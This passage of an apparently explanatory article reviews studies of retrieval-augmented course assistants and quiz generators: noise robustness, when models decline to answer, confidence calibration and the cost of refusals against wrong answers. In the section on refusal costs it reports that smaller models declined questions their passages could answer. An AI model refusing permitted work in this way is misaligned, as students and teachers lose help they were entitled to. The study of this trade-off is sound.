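| Qwen3-14B | 30.9 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
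| Qwen3-32B | 31.5 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

For the two smaller models, moving the instruction alone produced more than three quarters of the gain, so the position of the passages explains little of the gain. Placing the instruction so close to the answer may also have made the replies more concise, which could raise F1 because it measures how closely a reply matches the accepted wording. For Qwen3-32B, however, only moving the passages helped.

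Tang and colleagues also found that the method helped when every passage was random and when the passage contained a planted wrong answer. It made little difference to the larger models when all the passages were correct, which supports the view that it helps them resist noise. The method requires control over the model's reasoning text, which developers have with downloadable models but usually not with hosted services.

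### Is better reasoning enough?

A model can also use its reasoning to decide what to search for next. *TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among three separately trained models. The first search uses the original question. A judge model then checks whether the results are sufficient. If they are not, a query model writes up to eight new keywords and the software searches again, for at most three rounds. An answer model then writes a reply from the collected passages.

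To train the judge, the researchers had the answer model attempt each question 16 times from the same passages. They labelled the passages sufficient if all 16 answers were right and insufficient if all were wrong, and discarded mixed cases. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the answer model got 18.6% of questions right when the judge decided when to stop, compared with 15.9% for the best fixed number of rounds.

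They then replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked about 1,000th. The table compares TRIO with Search-R1, a single model trained by trial and error to reason and search, and with DRAG, in which several models debate what to retrieve.

| System | MuSiQue: normal | One replaced | Three replaced | Bamboogle: normal | One replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
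| Search-R1 | 18.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 46.4% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| DRAG | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| TRIO (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 17.1% | 13.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning does not guarantee robustness to noise. Search-R1's fall from 15.3% to 1.4% supports this, but Search-R1 is only one system. Replacing passages also removes evidence, so the test does not isolate the effect of noise. A fall this large may even mean that the search procedure broke down, for example by stopping too early.

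Reasoning seems most useful when the model can compare a passage with a fact from its training data, such as which country Northern Ireland belongs to. The model has less to reason from when a lecturer's own convention is missing from both the passages and the training data. It should then decline to answer, but reasoning does not reliably make it do so. *EARS* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have declined.

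In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about items that appeared after their collection of wiki pages ended. Without retrieval, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to decline to answer, and no model more likely. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3-32B wrongly replied that no such item exists. A course assistant could make the same mistake when a student asks about a method from this week's lecture before anyone has uploaded the slides. With retrieval, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

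### Are the passages sufficient?

Many course assistants rely on an instruction in the prompt to decide when to refuse, as did the Spanish assistant that answered a question about OpenShift from Kubernetes text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more explicit test, which counts the context as sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can run it on live requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

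Suppose a student asks which way water moves in osmosis. Passage A is sufficient, while C and E are not, however similar they are to the question. The misprinted worksheet is also sufficient because it gives a definite answer, even though that answer is wrong. If the search returns both the worksheet and passage A, the context is insufficient because they contradict each other.

Joren and colleagues found that models refused less often when given passages. The share of questions refused fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this fall is desirable, since the passages answered many of the questions. More worryingly, a later article, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient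 ones.

DeclineCraft gives a more favourable picture of newer models. Its unanswerable questions had no answer in the passages or, as far as the researchers could tell, in the models' training data. In 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, five retrieved passages made the model more likely to decline to answer. For example, a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour apparently made the absence of copper easier to detect. Retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced this benefit, as did rewriting the query and reranking the results. Letting models search again when they judged their passages insufficient significantly reduced correct refusals in 30 of the 40 combinations, and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Methods that make search results look more relevant can therefore make a missing answer harder to detect. Larger and more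 recent models were not reliably better at refusing.

An instruction to decline is even less effective when a passage is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and tested whether small models would decline to answer. As the title indicates, prompting did not make them decline. The altered passage still appears to answer the question, so the model would have to detect the error from its own knowledge.

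Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict for general questions. Joren and colleagues' models still answered 35% to 62% of general questions correctly when the context was insufficient, from memory, by combining fragments or by guessing between two options. The researchers therefore used a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the generator's confidence and a label for whether the context is sufficient. The system refuses when the predicted risk is too high. At a given refusal rate, this raised the proportion of the system's answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, although the label did not improve Gemma's results on one set of questions. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they refused.

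### Confidence, and whether to search at all

A system that refuses at low confidence needs confidence figures that mean something. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence with each answer. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

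With real search results, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 0.4 for every model. A gap of 0.4 means, for example, that a model reports 90% confidence in each of ten answers but gets only five right. Adding two irrelevant passages to a passage containing the answer raised the models' confidence, even when the added passages had nothing to do with the question. With false passages, confidence stayed about the same while the answers became less reliable.

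NOVA trains models to follow three rules: rely on memory when passages conflict, ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on memory when no passage helps. The models first judge whether each passage can answer the question, then give an answer and a confidence figure. Training on about 2,000 such examples reduced the average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30. Stating the rules in the prompt, without training, reduced it to 0.35. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory, so a school could not take even the trained models' confidence figures literally. Two of the rules also make the model rely on memory, which would undermine an assistant meant to follow the course.

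Another option is to skip the search when it would do more harm than good. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, define the benefit as:

gain = log (answer quality with passages / answer quality without)

A negative gain means the passages made the answer worse, which happened on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. The quality scores are continuous, so some of these losses may come from slight differences in wording.

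Features of the question alone, such as how rare its words are, barely predicted the gain. The best predictor compared the two finished answers, so the system has to write both. A probe needs less computation, as it reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything. The table shows the probe's effect on Falcon-3-10B with keyword search, where GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1.

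| Strategy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Use the probe's prediction | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice each time | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

The probe scored at most 2.4 points higher than always using passages. On HotpotQA, its advantage with this model disappeared when a stronger vector search replaced the keyword search. Dado and colleagues also had to train the probe inside an open model. Improving the search is probably a better use of a school's effort.

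### What a refusal costs

For a system that can refuse, coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an osmosis assistant with three possible settings receives 100 requests.

| Setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
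| Always answers | 74 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 74% |
| Moderate | 68 | 10 | 22 | 78% | 87% |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 48 | 52% | 96% |

Moving from the first setting to the moderate one avoids 16 wrong answers but adds 22 refusals, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times (22/16) as bad as a refusal. Moving from the moderate setting to the strict one avoids 8 more wrong answers but adds 26 more refusals, so a wrong answer has to be more than 3.25 times (26/8) as bad.

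For a student revising alone, a wrong answer can easily do that much harm, because nobody else sees it before the exam. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a study of one AI-assisted course, 7 of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. After a refusal, the student has to spend a few minutes with the textbook or message the teacher. A refusal does more harm late at night before a deadline, or if the student turns to a general chatbot that has no course material. Linking to the nearest relevant page would reduce that harm.

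When a quiz generator declines to write a question, the teacher has to write it by hand, which is the work the tool was meant to save. A faulty question does little harm if the teacher notices and deletes it, but a wrong answer key that the teacher misses affects the whole class. How readily the generator should decline therefore depends on how many errors the teacher catches.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to decline questions that their passages could answer. A small model with a low error rate may therefore still be refusing many questions unnecessarily.

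### Checking the finished text

Software can check each draft for faithfulness, then delete or rewrite the claims that fail. Such checks fix some faults better than others. The filter that Amanlou and colleagues added to their passage-based quiz generator removed most of the repeated questions but few of the unsupported answer keys.

A stricter approach is to make the generator copy its evidence word for word. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), forcing models to do this did not make them worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Exact quotations help a reader compare an answer with its source, but CourseChat gave a genuine quotation alongside its false guarantee about holding cash.

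Automated reviewers seem to have particular trouble noticing missing content. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a psychology paper is much longer than a quiz, but the results suggest checking material with two different models. Both may still miss an omission, such as plant cells left out of a lesson on osmosis.

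### How many errors do teachers catch?

The closest evidence comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the planted false positives, where the AI reports something that is not there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it misses something that is. Experts also did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, barely more than the 17% for correct ratings.

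A biology teacher would probably catch more errors in an osmosis quiz, because checking which way water moves is more clear-cut than judging a video. Suppose that a caught error is as bad for the teacher as a refusal (1 unit of harm) and a missed error is 10 times as bad. At a catch rate of 44%, the average faulty draft does 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 10 = 6.0 units of harm, which is above 3.25 and favours the strict setting. At 90%, it does 1.9 units, which favours the moderate setting. A generator that never refuses is best only if the teacher catches about 96% of errors or more.

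Teachers may catch fewer AI errors when they trust the AI. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, reports that 72% said they used AI instead of web search partly because they found it more trustworthy. It also warns that a single definitive answer can mislead.

A British classroom trial looks more reassuring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model and flagged factual errors in five. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. Nobody planted errors in this trial, so the number that tutors missed is unknown. Even if they caught only 44%, about 11 messages would have contained errors, or 0.3%. But the published examples are short prompts to a student, which make far fewer claims than a page of lesson text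 or a four-option question.

A teacher can catch errors in a quiz more easily by answering each question before looking at the key. This takes longer than reading through the draft, but if the key reverses the direction of osmosis, for example, it will conflict with the answer the teacher wrote down. To find missing topics, the teacher needs to separately check the quiz against a list of what the class has covered.
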